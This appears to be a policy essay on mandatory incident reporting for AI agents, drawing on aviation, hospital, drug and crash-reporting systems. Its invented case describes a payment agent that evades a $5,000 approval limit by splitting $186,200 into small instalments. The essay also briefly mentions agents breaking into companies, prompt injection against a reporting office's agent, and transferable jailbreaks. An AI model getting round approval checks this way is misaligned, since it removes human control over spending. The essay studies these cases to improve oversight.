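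The federal baseline for government computer logs is a reasonable model. It requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. A law could apply the same periods to agents that can spend money, change outside systems or read other people's data, and shorter periods to other agents. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Once a company suspects an incident, it should pause deletion and tell its suppliers to do the same.

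If a contract forbids the developer to store data, the deployer can keep the log instead. The deployer's software assembles the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls, so it handles nearly everything an investigator would want. Reasoning text is the likely exception, since some developers give customers only a summary of it.

A year of logs is also a year of other people's secrets in one place. Companies should encrypt them, restrict who can open them and store customers' names separately. The central office will need at least the same protection. Pustozerova and colleagues describe several ways to abuse a reporting system:

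- An attacker could provoke an incident at a company just to force its confidential information into a report.
- A competitor could file carefully chosen reports, then compare them with the published totals to work out what happened at a rival.
- If the office used an agent to read reports, hidden text in one of them could make that agent leak the others.

One proposal would replace narratives with standard categories, each broad enough to cover several incidents. That is sensible for publication, but it would weaken the reports themselves, because new hazards seldom fit existing categories. The office could receive a narrative and publish only the categories.

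### Why a duty to report needs a duty to monitor

Logs only help if someone reviews them, and a company that doesn't monitor its agents won't find incidents to report. A duty to report without a duty to monitor therefore gives companies a reason not to check what their agents do.

Even companies with large safety teams struggle with monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The federal guidance includes two practices on the subject, one on monitoring for unexpected activity and one on validating and securing the monitors.

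A legal minimum could have four parts. Software would check every covered agent's actions against its limits, and a named person would respond to the alerts. The company would periodically stage harmless violations and count how many the software caught. Its quarterly summary would include that count and the share of agent activity the software had checked. Small deployers could leave all of this to their software supplier, and most would have to.

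The strongest objection is that monitoring agents means monitoring the people who use them. An automated check that reads every prompt will read employees' and customers' private requests. Checking tool calls first, and opening the prompts only after an alert, would reduce the intrusion but miss some misconduct, such as a lie that an agent types into an ordinary form.

### A first report and a follow-up

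In this invented case, a dental wholesaler rents an agent from a software company to pay its invoices. A manager must approve any payment over $5,000. On the night of 1 March, the agent pays one supplier $186,200 in 38 instalments of $4,900. The wholesaler notices the next morning and tells the software company, which files the report on 4 March, within 72 hours. The sum is well above the €100,000 threshold suggested earlier.

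| Field | First report, 4 March | Follow-up, 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent made 38 payments to one supplier between 11.10 pm and 12.25 am, without approval | All 38 were for one invoice |
| How the company found out | The wholesaler's finance manager saw the bank balance at 9.40 am | The monitoring software raised no alert because each payment was below the limit |
| Harm | $186,200 paid out; recovery unknown | The supplier had misplaced a decimal point and was owed $18,620. It returned the other $167,580 |
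| Attacker suspected? | Unknown at this time | No; the supplier confirmed its mistake |
| Versions | Model version; agent software 4.2, installed on 26 February | Change log: version 4.2 dropped a check that added up payments to the same supplier |
| Instructions in force | Pay suppliers by the due date; get approval above $5,000 | The invoice was due that night |
| Tools and permissions | Bank payments, through the wholesaler's account; approval requests | The agent asked for approval six times and got an error each time |
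| Cause | Unknown at this time | System: the missing check. Contextual: the failed approval tool and the wrong invoice. Cognitive: the agent split the payment to avoid the limit |
| Test of the cause | None yet | With the approval tool off, the agent split the payment in 13 of 20 reruns; with it on, in none |
| Evidence kept | Full logs, bank records and a copy of version 4.2; deletion suspended | The model's developer has added the full reasoning text |
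| Others at risk | Unknown at this time | Two other customers had smaller split payments; both told on 10 March |
| Repairs | Agent suspended | Check restored; the agent now stops if the approval tool fails |

The software company would have sent a short update on 10 March, as soon as it learnt about the other customers. Neither report contains the wholesaler's account number or the complete logs, which the office could request if it doubted the explanation.

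*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that the first priority is to preserve the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. On 4 March the obvious explanation was fraud. If the software company had settled on that, it might have blocked the supplier and left version 4.2 running. The company also had to act quickly to save the reasoning text, because the model's developer deletes customers' records after 30 days. Without a request to keep them, the records would have been deleted on 31 March, three days before the follow-up.

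The reruns make the explanation more convincing than the reasoning text alone could. They don't show why the agent split the payment in 13 runs and not in the other seven, and the software company may never find out. But the company doesn't need to know that to make the agent stop when the approval tool fails.

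## Getting candid reports: compulsion, confidentiality and penalties

In the wholesaler's case, the software company told the central office that version 4.2 of its agent no longer checked for repeated payments. Investigators need to know this because other customers use the same version. The wholesaler's lawyers would want to know it too, since it suggests that the software company removed a safeguard days before its agent paid out $186,200. A company that expected a lawsuit might report only that it had found and fixed a software fault, which would be true but of little help to anyone else.

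Hoefer says regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs could all use a frank report against the company that wrote it. Congress can require a company to file a report, but requiring a good explanation is much harder. American aviation has worked on this problem for fifty years.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

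The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. A pilot who descends too early may have broken an FAA rule, so a report to the FAA could be a confession to the agency that can suspend the pilot's licence. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts can use it to ask the reporter questions, then they date-stamp it and return it as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account. The FAA has promised not to ask for identities, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

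Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
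- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Without removing the names, NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA.

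ASRS also doesn't replace mandatory reports. Aircraft operators must still notify the safety board of accidents and certain serious incidents, so the voluntary system mostly collects the smaller errors and close calls that those rules don't cover.

NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, according to its 2025 *Supporting Statement*. Airlines forward 107,100 of them from their internal reporting systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. Since 1976 ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one alert for every 280 reports.

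NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight, and played a part in the origins of the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. NASA is describing its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Even so, most reporting schemes can be credited with less.

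### A few companies instead of thousands of pilots

NASA notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. Each pilot is one of many thousands, many of whom fly the same approach. By contrast, three companies' models account for nearly all the break-ins disclosed in 2026. Even if the central office removed OpenAI's name from a report about 1,200 agents exchanging messages during a hacking test, rival companies could probably guess whose agents they were.

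A large developer would therefore have to rely on confidentiality, a promise to limit who may read the report. Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity because someone still holds the developer's name, and a court or a later Congress could demand it. Anonymity could still work for most deployers, since thousands of dental practices, for example, may use similar agents.

The ban on using reports as evidence would transfer easily to AI, but the conditions for waiving penalties would need to change. No developer told its agents to attack real companies, so nearly every incident of 2026 would count as inadvertent. An AI rule should also deny the waiver for recklessness, such as restarting a test without closing a known route to the internet. The five-year condition would be too strict, because Anthropic disclosed six cases in 2026 and could have lost its protection after the first. A better rule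 would withdraw protection when a company fails to fix a cause it has already reported.

The 10-day condition is useful because the 10 days can start when the pilot should have known. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a developer that ignored its own alerts could not claim to have reported promptly.

Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes an FAA programme that encourages airlines to disclose violations before inspectors detect them. An airline's position is closer to an AI developer's, and the programme puts pressure on a company to report before somebody else does. A similar offer would have given Google a strong reason to report its model's break-ins in July, when it learnt of them, instead of waiting until a newspaper asked in September.

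Neither FAA programme prevents private lawsuits, since the FAA can waive only its own penalties. AI companies may fear lawsuits more than a $1 million state fine, so an AI reporting system copied from ASRS would lack the protection they probably want most.

### How much goes unreported

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of under-reporting, because investigators can compare reports with medical records. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for a national sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers found 299 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals about each one.

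HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had recorded 94 of the 266 patient harm events they gave responses about in their own systems. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 to an outside body, and they reported five. State rules applied to eight of the 15, and hospitals reported only one of these. Two of the events they failed to report to states had contributed to patients' deaths.

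Fifteen events is a small sample, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital answered "don't know". But its earlier study, from 2012, found an even lower rate. States required reports on 35 of the 293 events in that study, and hospitals reported three events in all.

The same data suggest that requiring reports helps. In the later study, hospitals reported a third of the events they had to report, but only seven of the other 79, or 9%. The comparison is imperfect because many of the events with mandatory reporting were more serious, and the count left out some voluntary reports that federal law keeps confidential.

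Much of the underreporting seems to come from misunderstanding. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often failed to record events because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. One hospital did not report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found it developed more than three days after admission. Threatening a fine does little good if employees don't realise that an event is reportable.

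Voluntary reports can miss nearly all incidents. *Detection and Notification*, a textbook chapter on incident reporting, describes an eight-month study of drug-related harm in nine hospital units. Researchers read patients' charts, a computer separately searched for warning signs such as an order for an antidote, and nurses and pharmacists could report events voluntarily. The three methods together found 617 events, of which chart review found 65%, the computer 45% and voluntary reports 4%.

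The computer raised 2,620 alarms to find 275 real events, so about nine in ten alarms were false. It also missed many events that the chart reviewers found. An AI developer that relied on a single automated search could expect both problems. But the computer still found 12 times as many events as the staff reported, which supports requiring companies to search their records as well as report what they happen to notice.

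### A legal shield for hospitals

In 2005 Congress gave hospitals the protection from lawsuits that ASRS lacks. Hospitals can send an account of a harmful event to a patient safety organisation, which analyses such accounts for its members. With limited exceptions, a court cannot order the hospital to give that account to a plaintiff. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still obtain the original facts.

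More than half of acute care hospitals had joined a patient safety organisation by 2019, and nearly all of them found it valuable, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). The scheme has done much less for national learning. Only three of 44 organisations that worked with hospitals sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while a single organisation collects about 500,000 a year.

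Some hospitals don't trust the protection because state courts have interpreted it in different ways, and some fear that the health department will punish them for what they share, although the department sees only anonymised data. Other obstacles are that many organisations use incompatible forms and see little benefit in the database. HHS OIG based much of this on interviews with five of the organisations, four hospitals and several experts, so its findings are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

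Patient advocates told the inspector general that some hospitals may report events to these organisations solely to hide them from patients and their families. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens, but AI companies would be tempted to do the same. A federal law should therefore protect the explanation that a company writes for the central office and leave its logs, change records and emails available to courts. It should also state that the protection applies in state courts and never excuses a company from warning victims.

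### Should reporting be compulsory?

Critics of compulsion argue that it produces poor reports. *Detection and Notification* quotes one, Cohen, who found that American states used mandatory reports of serious medical errors almost entirely to punish people. Cohen thinks voluntary, non-punitive programmes reveal more about causes because staff can tell the whole story without fear. *Detection and Notification* responds that most of these faults come from how officials used the reports rather than from compulsion itself. This is persuasive only if the law limits what officials can do with a report.

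A worse problem with a voluntary system is that the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. NASA's railway reporting system offers protection similar to that of ASRS but receives only about 4,000 reports a year, partly because most railway companies never joined. A purely voluntary system for AI incidents would be even more vulnerable, since it could miss a large share of all incidents if one large developer stayed out.

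In comments to Bloomberg Government, Caroline Jeanmarie proposed a compromise in which reports would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but reporting Google's break-ins, which the company chose not to disclose, would probably have been voluntary.

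Voluntary reporting also puts the burden on conscientious organisations. In 1999 a Massachusetts hospital discovered two misread prostate biopsies, re-examined 279 from the same period and found 20 errors. Its lawyers advised that it had no duty to report them, but it told the state anyway. When it asked professional bodies for help re-reading about 6,000 other biopsies, they repeatedly asked why it wanted to expose more errors. A legal duty would at least have settled whether the hospital should report the errors it found.

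Some companies under compulsion will have their lawyers write as little as possible, but even a minimal report gives the office a date, a company and a reason to ask for the logs. Without a report, the office has nothing to follow up, which favours compulsion for serious incidents. For minor ones, the quarterly counts proposed earlier would be enough, and companies could volunteer fuller accounts under the same protection.

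If every report stays secret, the public cannot tell which companies have repeated failures or whether the office does anything about them. But immediate publication would encourage vague reports and could reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it. The office could publish the basic facts after 90 days, including the company's name, the type of incident and whether the repair was complete. It could wait longer if the weakness had not been fixed. Companies would dislike being named, though the largest developers' incidents became public in 2026 anyway, often in ways less favorable to them.

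Small firms such as dental practices would find the duty to report harder to meet, but their software suppliers could forward reports for them, as airlines do for their staff. An ASRS report takes about half an hour, and forwarding saves airline staff from writing the same account twice.

At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warned against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. Engineers might stop warning rivals if doing so could start a legal deadline. The law could specify that sharing a warning does not by itself start the deadline, while keeping the duty to report any incident behind it.

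### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Congress is also considering bills that would make candid reporting riskier. One, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut), would hold operators and developers criminally and civilly liable when AI agents hack computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main provisions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute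 both operators and developers. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

A good argument for the bill is that hacking laws that require proof of intent fit agents badly, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September. Hawley compared agents to other products and argued that companies should pay for harm caused by reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company that expects to pay for break-ins has more reason to prevent them.

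A developer that could be prosecuted would also have more reason to say little about its incidents. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills knows they can hack, so a trial might depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. A good incident report explains which precautions failed and who had noticed beforehand. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their executives and engineers do, and a person who feared prison might refuse to write or sign the report.

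Congress could reduce this conflict by barring prosecutors from using the protected explanation as evidence, while letting them build a case from logs and witnesses. This bar would make some prosecutions harder, because investigators would have to show that their evidence did not come from the explanation. Judges could also lower penalties for prompt, honest reports and raise them for concealment.

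Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. This might discourage candour less than the Hawley–Murphy approach, because an admission that engineers missed an alert matters less to the case if the company must pay whether or not it was careless. However, the company would still have a reason to hide the incident itself.

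Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would lower the legal barriers to third-party lawsuits against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If Congress passed either this bill or the Hawley–Murphy bill without protecting reports, it could weaken a reporting duty that it created at the same time. It is unclear whether the Hawley–Murphy bill can pass, because Hawley's position differs from the White House's and most other Republicans at the hearing put more emphasis on competing with China.

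### The 2015 information-sharing law

Legal protection for sharing information can lapse if it is temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share data on cyber threats with each other and the government, has lapsed several times in the past two years. Its current extension ends on 11 December. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would keep the law in force until 19 March.

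A coalition of 35 industry groups wants a longer extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*), and banks and utilities are among those asking for protection through 2035. The Trump administration has also called for a multiyear renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul will probably lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

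Renewing the law would help with only some AI incidents. The law protects technical information about attacks and defences, such as the addresses from which an agent attacked a server. It probably would not protect a company's account of why staff ignored an alert, and it has little to do with a false police tip. The task force's November discussion of legal protection was similarly limited to infrastructure companies that suffer attacks, and did not concern developers whose agents carry them out.

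An AI reporting law should contain its own permanent protection for the reports companies file. If Congress later changed the law, reports already filed should stay protected, because companies won't write frankly if the protection may expire before a lawsuit begins.

### Whistleblowers and fines for silence

*Detection and Notification* describes two main ways a company that hides an incident can be caught: an insider may report it, or somebody may find it in the records. The central office should therefore accept confidential reports from employees and contractors. Several groups of OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and any of them could have used such a channel.

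California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but mainly employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they raise concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law. A federal rule should protect anyone who works on or tests an agent, including staff at testing firms such as Irregular, and should cover any incident the company must report.

Removing a whistleblower's name may not hide their identity if only four people worked on the test. The office could make the source harder to guess by asking the company for several weeks of records instead of one incriminating log. The law should also let employees recover their jobs and lost pay if the company retaliates. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, so the office should check the records before it accuses anyone.

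An employee's report should not fulfil the company's own duty to report, because managers could then leave the risk of reporting to their staff. But the company should not automatically lose its protection because an employee has reported, provided that it reports by its own deadline.

Fines must be large enough that a company expects to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose the office would discover one hidden incident in ten. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then cost a company that hid an incident $100,000 on average, which is probably less than it would spend on a single lawsuit. A maximum of 3% of revenue, as in the EU, would raise that average to $30 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

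The largest fines should be for deliberate concealment and false reports. A company that misunderstood the definition should get a correction first, because the hospital evidence suggests that such mistakes will be common. A company that searches its old records and promptly reports what it finds should not be fined for lateness.

### Four combinations

| Combination | Main benefit | What it gives up |
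|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports with immunity, as in ASRS | Full accounts from those who take part | Reports from companies that prefer silence |
| Compulsory reports with no protection | A record of more serious incidents | Much of the explanation, since lawyers will keep it short |
| Compulsory reports that stay secret | Franker explanations | The public's ability to judge companies and the office |
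| Compulsory reports in two parts, with usable facts and a protected explanation | A public record and a better account of causes | Plaintiffs' and prosecutors' use of the company's own analysis |

The two-part report looks best for serious incidents. In the first part, a company would give the date, the harm, the systems involved and the people it had warned. The office could publish these facts later, and courts could use them. In the second part, the company would explain the cause, the tests it had run and what its staff had known. Nobody could use that part to sue, fine or prosecute the company or its employees, except for lying in it.

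Companies would try to move embarrassing facts into the protected part, so the office would need the power to move them back. Even then, there would be disputes over what belongs in the protected part. In the wholesaler's case, the missing check in version 4.2 is both a fact about the software and part of the explanation. A court could still obtain the change log, but not the results of the tests the software company ran for the government, which showed that the agent split the payment in 13 of 20 reruns. A wholesaler that sued would have to pay its own expert to repeat those tests.

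## Finding system-wide risks in pooled reports

In the wholesaler's case, the software company found that version 4.2 of its agent had also split payments for two other customers. It could check only customers who used its product, so it could not tell whether rival suppliers' agents were splitting payments too, perhaps because they ran on the same model. An office that received reports from every supplier could compare them, which is the strongest reason to pool reports nationally.

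### What agents share

A system-wide risk from AI agents is a hazard that can cause failures at many organisations at once, because their agents share a component or weakness or because the agents affect one another. A faulty model update is one such hazard. Shared tools can have a similar effect. For example, if a popular payment service starts rejecting approval requests, thousands of agents may look for a way around it.

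Models from different developers can have the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak for one language model can also work on many others.

Agents can also cause trouble together even when each works as designed. Suppose a hotel's agent raises prices when rooms sell quickly, and travel agencies' agents book early when prices rise. These bookings push prices up further, which brings more early bookings. The hotel and the agencies would each see only their own agent following its instructions.

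A large developer can spot some of these problems itself, but it would not see a rival's agents failing with the same tool.

### Forty businesses and one model update

Suppose forty businesses use agents that run on the same model. Each can expect 0.05 unauthorised purchases a month, or one every 20 months. The developer then updates the model, and each business's rate triples to 0.15 a month.

A single business will now wait nearly seven months on average for its first unauthorised purchase (1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7). Even then, it will have little reason to blame the update, because it could have expected an occasional bad purchase anyway.

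The central office can add up all forty. Its expected monthly count rises from 2 (40 × 0.05) to 6 (40 × 0.15). The actual count will vary by chance, so the office needs to know how often the old rate would produce 6 or more. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k events when the office expects λ is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

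With λ = 2, the chance of 5 or fewer events is 98.3% and the chance of 6 or more is 1.7%, so a count of 6 is a good reason to suspect that something has changed. This does not mean the update is 98.3% likely to be at fault, because that probability also depends on how often updates cause this kind of trouble.

The office could still miss the change in the first month, because when it expects 6 events, the count reaches 6 or more only 55% of the time. On average, the office would need 1.8 monthly counts to raise the alarm, and a typical business would not yet have had its first event by then.

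The calculation fails if events come in bursts. An agent that splits one invoice into 38 payments has made one mistake, and an office that counted it as 38 would wrongly conclude that one business's problem was a national trend.

### When companies report 30% of events

Companies will miss some events and choose not to report others, for the reasons given in the previous section. If they report 30% of events, the office can expect 0.6 reports a month before the update and 1.8 after it. An alarm set at 6 reports would be almost useless, so the office would have to lower it to 3.

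| Share reported | Expected reports a month, before and after | Reports needed for an alarm | False alarm in a given month | Change detected in a given month | Average wait after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2, then 6 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 0.6, then 1.8 | 6 | Under 0.01% | 1% | 8 years |
| 30% | 0.6, then 1.8 | 3 | 2.3% | 27% | 3.7 months |

Under-reporting roughly doubles the delay in detecting a risk, even if the office adjusts its alarm. The office would still detect the risk sooner than one business could alone, so pooled reports don't have to be complete to be useful.

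A change in the reporting rate distorts the count more. If publicity raised the share of events that companies report from 30% to 90%, the expected number of reports would triple from 0.6 to 1.8, just as it would if the model caused three times as many events. Similarly, disclosures of agent break-ins rose sharply from July 2026, partly because companies had started searching old records. The office should therefore plot events by the date they happened and note how each company found them.

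### Fifty categories and ten false alarms a year

Suppose an office tracks 50 categories of event, each with an expected count of 2 a month, and an alarm goes off whenever a category reaches 6 in a month. Even if nothing changes, each category has a 1.66% chance of setting off a false alarm each month. The office can expect 0.83 false alarms a month (50 × 1.66%), or about ten a year. The chance of at least one in any given month is 57%.

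Raising the alarm threshold to 8 events would cut false alarms to fewer than one a year, but the average time to detect a real tripling would grow from 1.8 to 3.9 months. A small office might accept the longer wait for minor events and keep a lower threshold for dangerous ones.

Analysts can also dismiss some alarms by reading the reports. Six unauthorised purchases by agents on five unrelated models are probably a coincidence. But if all six agents received the same update that week, the office should call the developer.

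### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have a harder version of this problem, because they often don't know how many people take a drug. Instead, they compare shares of reports. If one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, which statisticians call disproportionality, analysts look into it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, explains a common measure called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It starts with a two-by-two table. This one uses invented figures for agents:

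| | Unauthorised purchases | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the updated model | A = 12 | B = 68 | 80 |
| All other agents | C = 60 | D = 1,140 | 1,200 |

The formula is:

PRR = [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)]

Unauthorised purchases make up 15% of reports about the updated model (12 of 80) and 5% of reports about other agents (60 of 1,200), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3. A PRR of 1 would mean the two shares were equal.

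Small numbers can produce a high PRR by luck, so analysts add other conditions. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what an analyst would expect if the model and the type of event were unrelated:

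χ² = (AD − BC)² × (A + B + C + D) ÷ [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

The value for the agent table is about 14, so the pattern easily qualifies. Drug researchers still use these thresholds, for example in *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, although the European Medicines Agency says there is no "gold standard" for choosing them.

The PRR is useful for a new office because underreporting doesn't distort it if every kind of event is underreported equally. If a supplier reports only 30% of its events of every kind, A and B shrink by the same proportion and the share stays at 15%. The office also doesn't need to know how much anyone uses the agents.

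But the comparison depends on everyone else's reports. Suppose another developer's agents also have a purchasing fault, which adds 240 reports to the second row. Unauthorised purchases now make up 21% of that row (300 of 1,440), and the updated model's PRR falls from 3 to 0.72. The updated model is as faulty as before, but the office no longer sees a signal. Drug analysts call this masking, and it is a particular danger for agents because nearly all the leading ones depend on three families of models. If all three families had the same weakness, there would be hardly any unaffected agents to compare them with.

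An update that tripled every kind of failure would also leave the PRR unchanged, because each kind would keep its share of the total. The office therefore needs the simple monthly counts as well.

If nobody else has reported a failure, C is zero and the PRR formula divides by zero. The European system sets the PRR to 99.9 in such cases so that somebody will look at the failure. An AI office should do the same, because new kinds of failure are among the things it most needs to find.

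The European Medicines Agency calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to stress that it may reflect only how people report. If a newspaper wrote about one company's agents making strange purchases, that company's customers might check their receipts and send in many reports, so analysts have to read the cases before they blame the model.

### A vaccine, a painkiller and 481 signals

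Medical reporting has had successes. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the federal Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage. Officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

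The 15 reports alone did not prove a link, because about that many infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance. But most of the reported cases had started within a week, and officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. The reports gave researchers a specific link to check, and studies of medical records then confirmed it.

Reporting did much worse with Vioxx, a painkiller sold in the United States from 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but many older patients have these anyway, so few doctors had reason to suspect it. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial in which 46 of about 1,300 patients taking it had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 taking a placebo.

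An agent breaking into a company, like a blocked bowel in a healthy infant, is rare and alarming enough for people to report. An update that made agents book the wrong date 50% more often would be harder to notice, like the heart attacks caused by Vioxx, because each business would see a familiar mistake and correct it. Testing the old and new versions on the same tasks would find that fault much sooner than waiting for reports. Bommasani and colleagues similarly regard reporting as a complement to trials and large studies.

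Most signals reflect problems that are already known. When Evans and colleagues applied their three conditions to 15 recently launched drugs in British data from 1996 to 1998, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation, and some of those may have been false alarms.

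Drug regulators can dismiss the 70% quickly because they have lists of known reactions. An AI office would start without such a list, so it would have to investigate a larger share of its signals in the first few years. That is another reason to begin with few categories. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because reporting systems with very broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. The office could add categories as it learnt which ones were useful.

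### Crash reports without mileage

Crash reporting for self-driving cars may be the closest existing model for reporting agent incidents. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. It covers vehicles that drive themselves and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly.

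*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used these reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The researchers started with 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and had to discard most of them.

| What the researchers kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1,692 |
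| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these with no human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates existed because two companies had to report the same crash. General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, for instance, both filed a report each time a Cruise vehicle crashed. Since June 2025 the order has generally required only one company to report, unless another has different information. NHTSA also gives reports an incident number so that users can match them, but warns that the number may be missing or wrong. Companies could mistype the shared case number proposed earlier for AI incidents, so the office should also check for matching dates and victims.

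A worse problem is that the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had those 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers could calculate this only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. The fourth row of the table shows 50 crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including those with a human supervisor, but nobody outside Cruise can tell which company had the better record.

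Companies also differ in how many crashes they detect. NHTSA explains that some manufacturers receive detailed data from their vehicles almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Those that receive the data may report more crashes simply because they know about more. Likewise, Anthropic may account for a large share of the agent cases described earlier simply because it detects more of them.

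Changes to reporting rules make trends hard to follow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* notes that the 2025 amendment no longer requires companies to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. A fall in reports after June 2025 might therefore have nothing to do with safety. If an AI office changes a definition, it should count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a few months to measure the difference.

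Outsiders have trouble checking the data because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the question of how much the public can learn from such redacted records. For agents, the version would link failures at forty businesses to one update. The office would see it even if the public could not, but publishing version numbers would let independent researchers find patterns the office missed.

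The order also covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of their vehicles getting in the way of emergency services, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency probably needed other sources to see this pattern.

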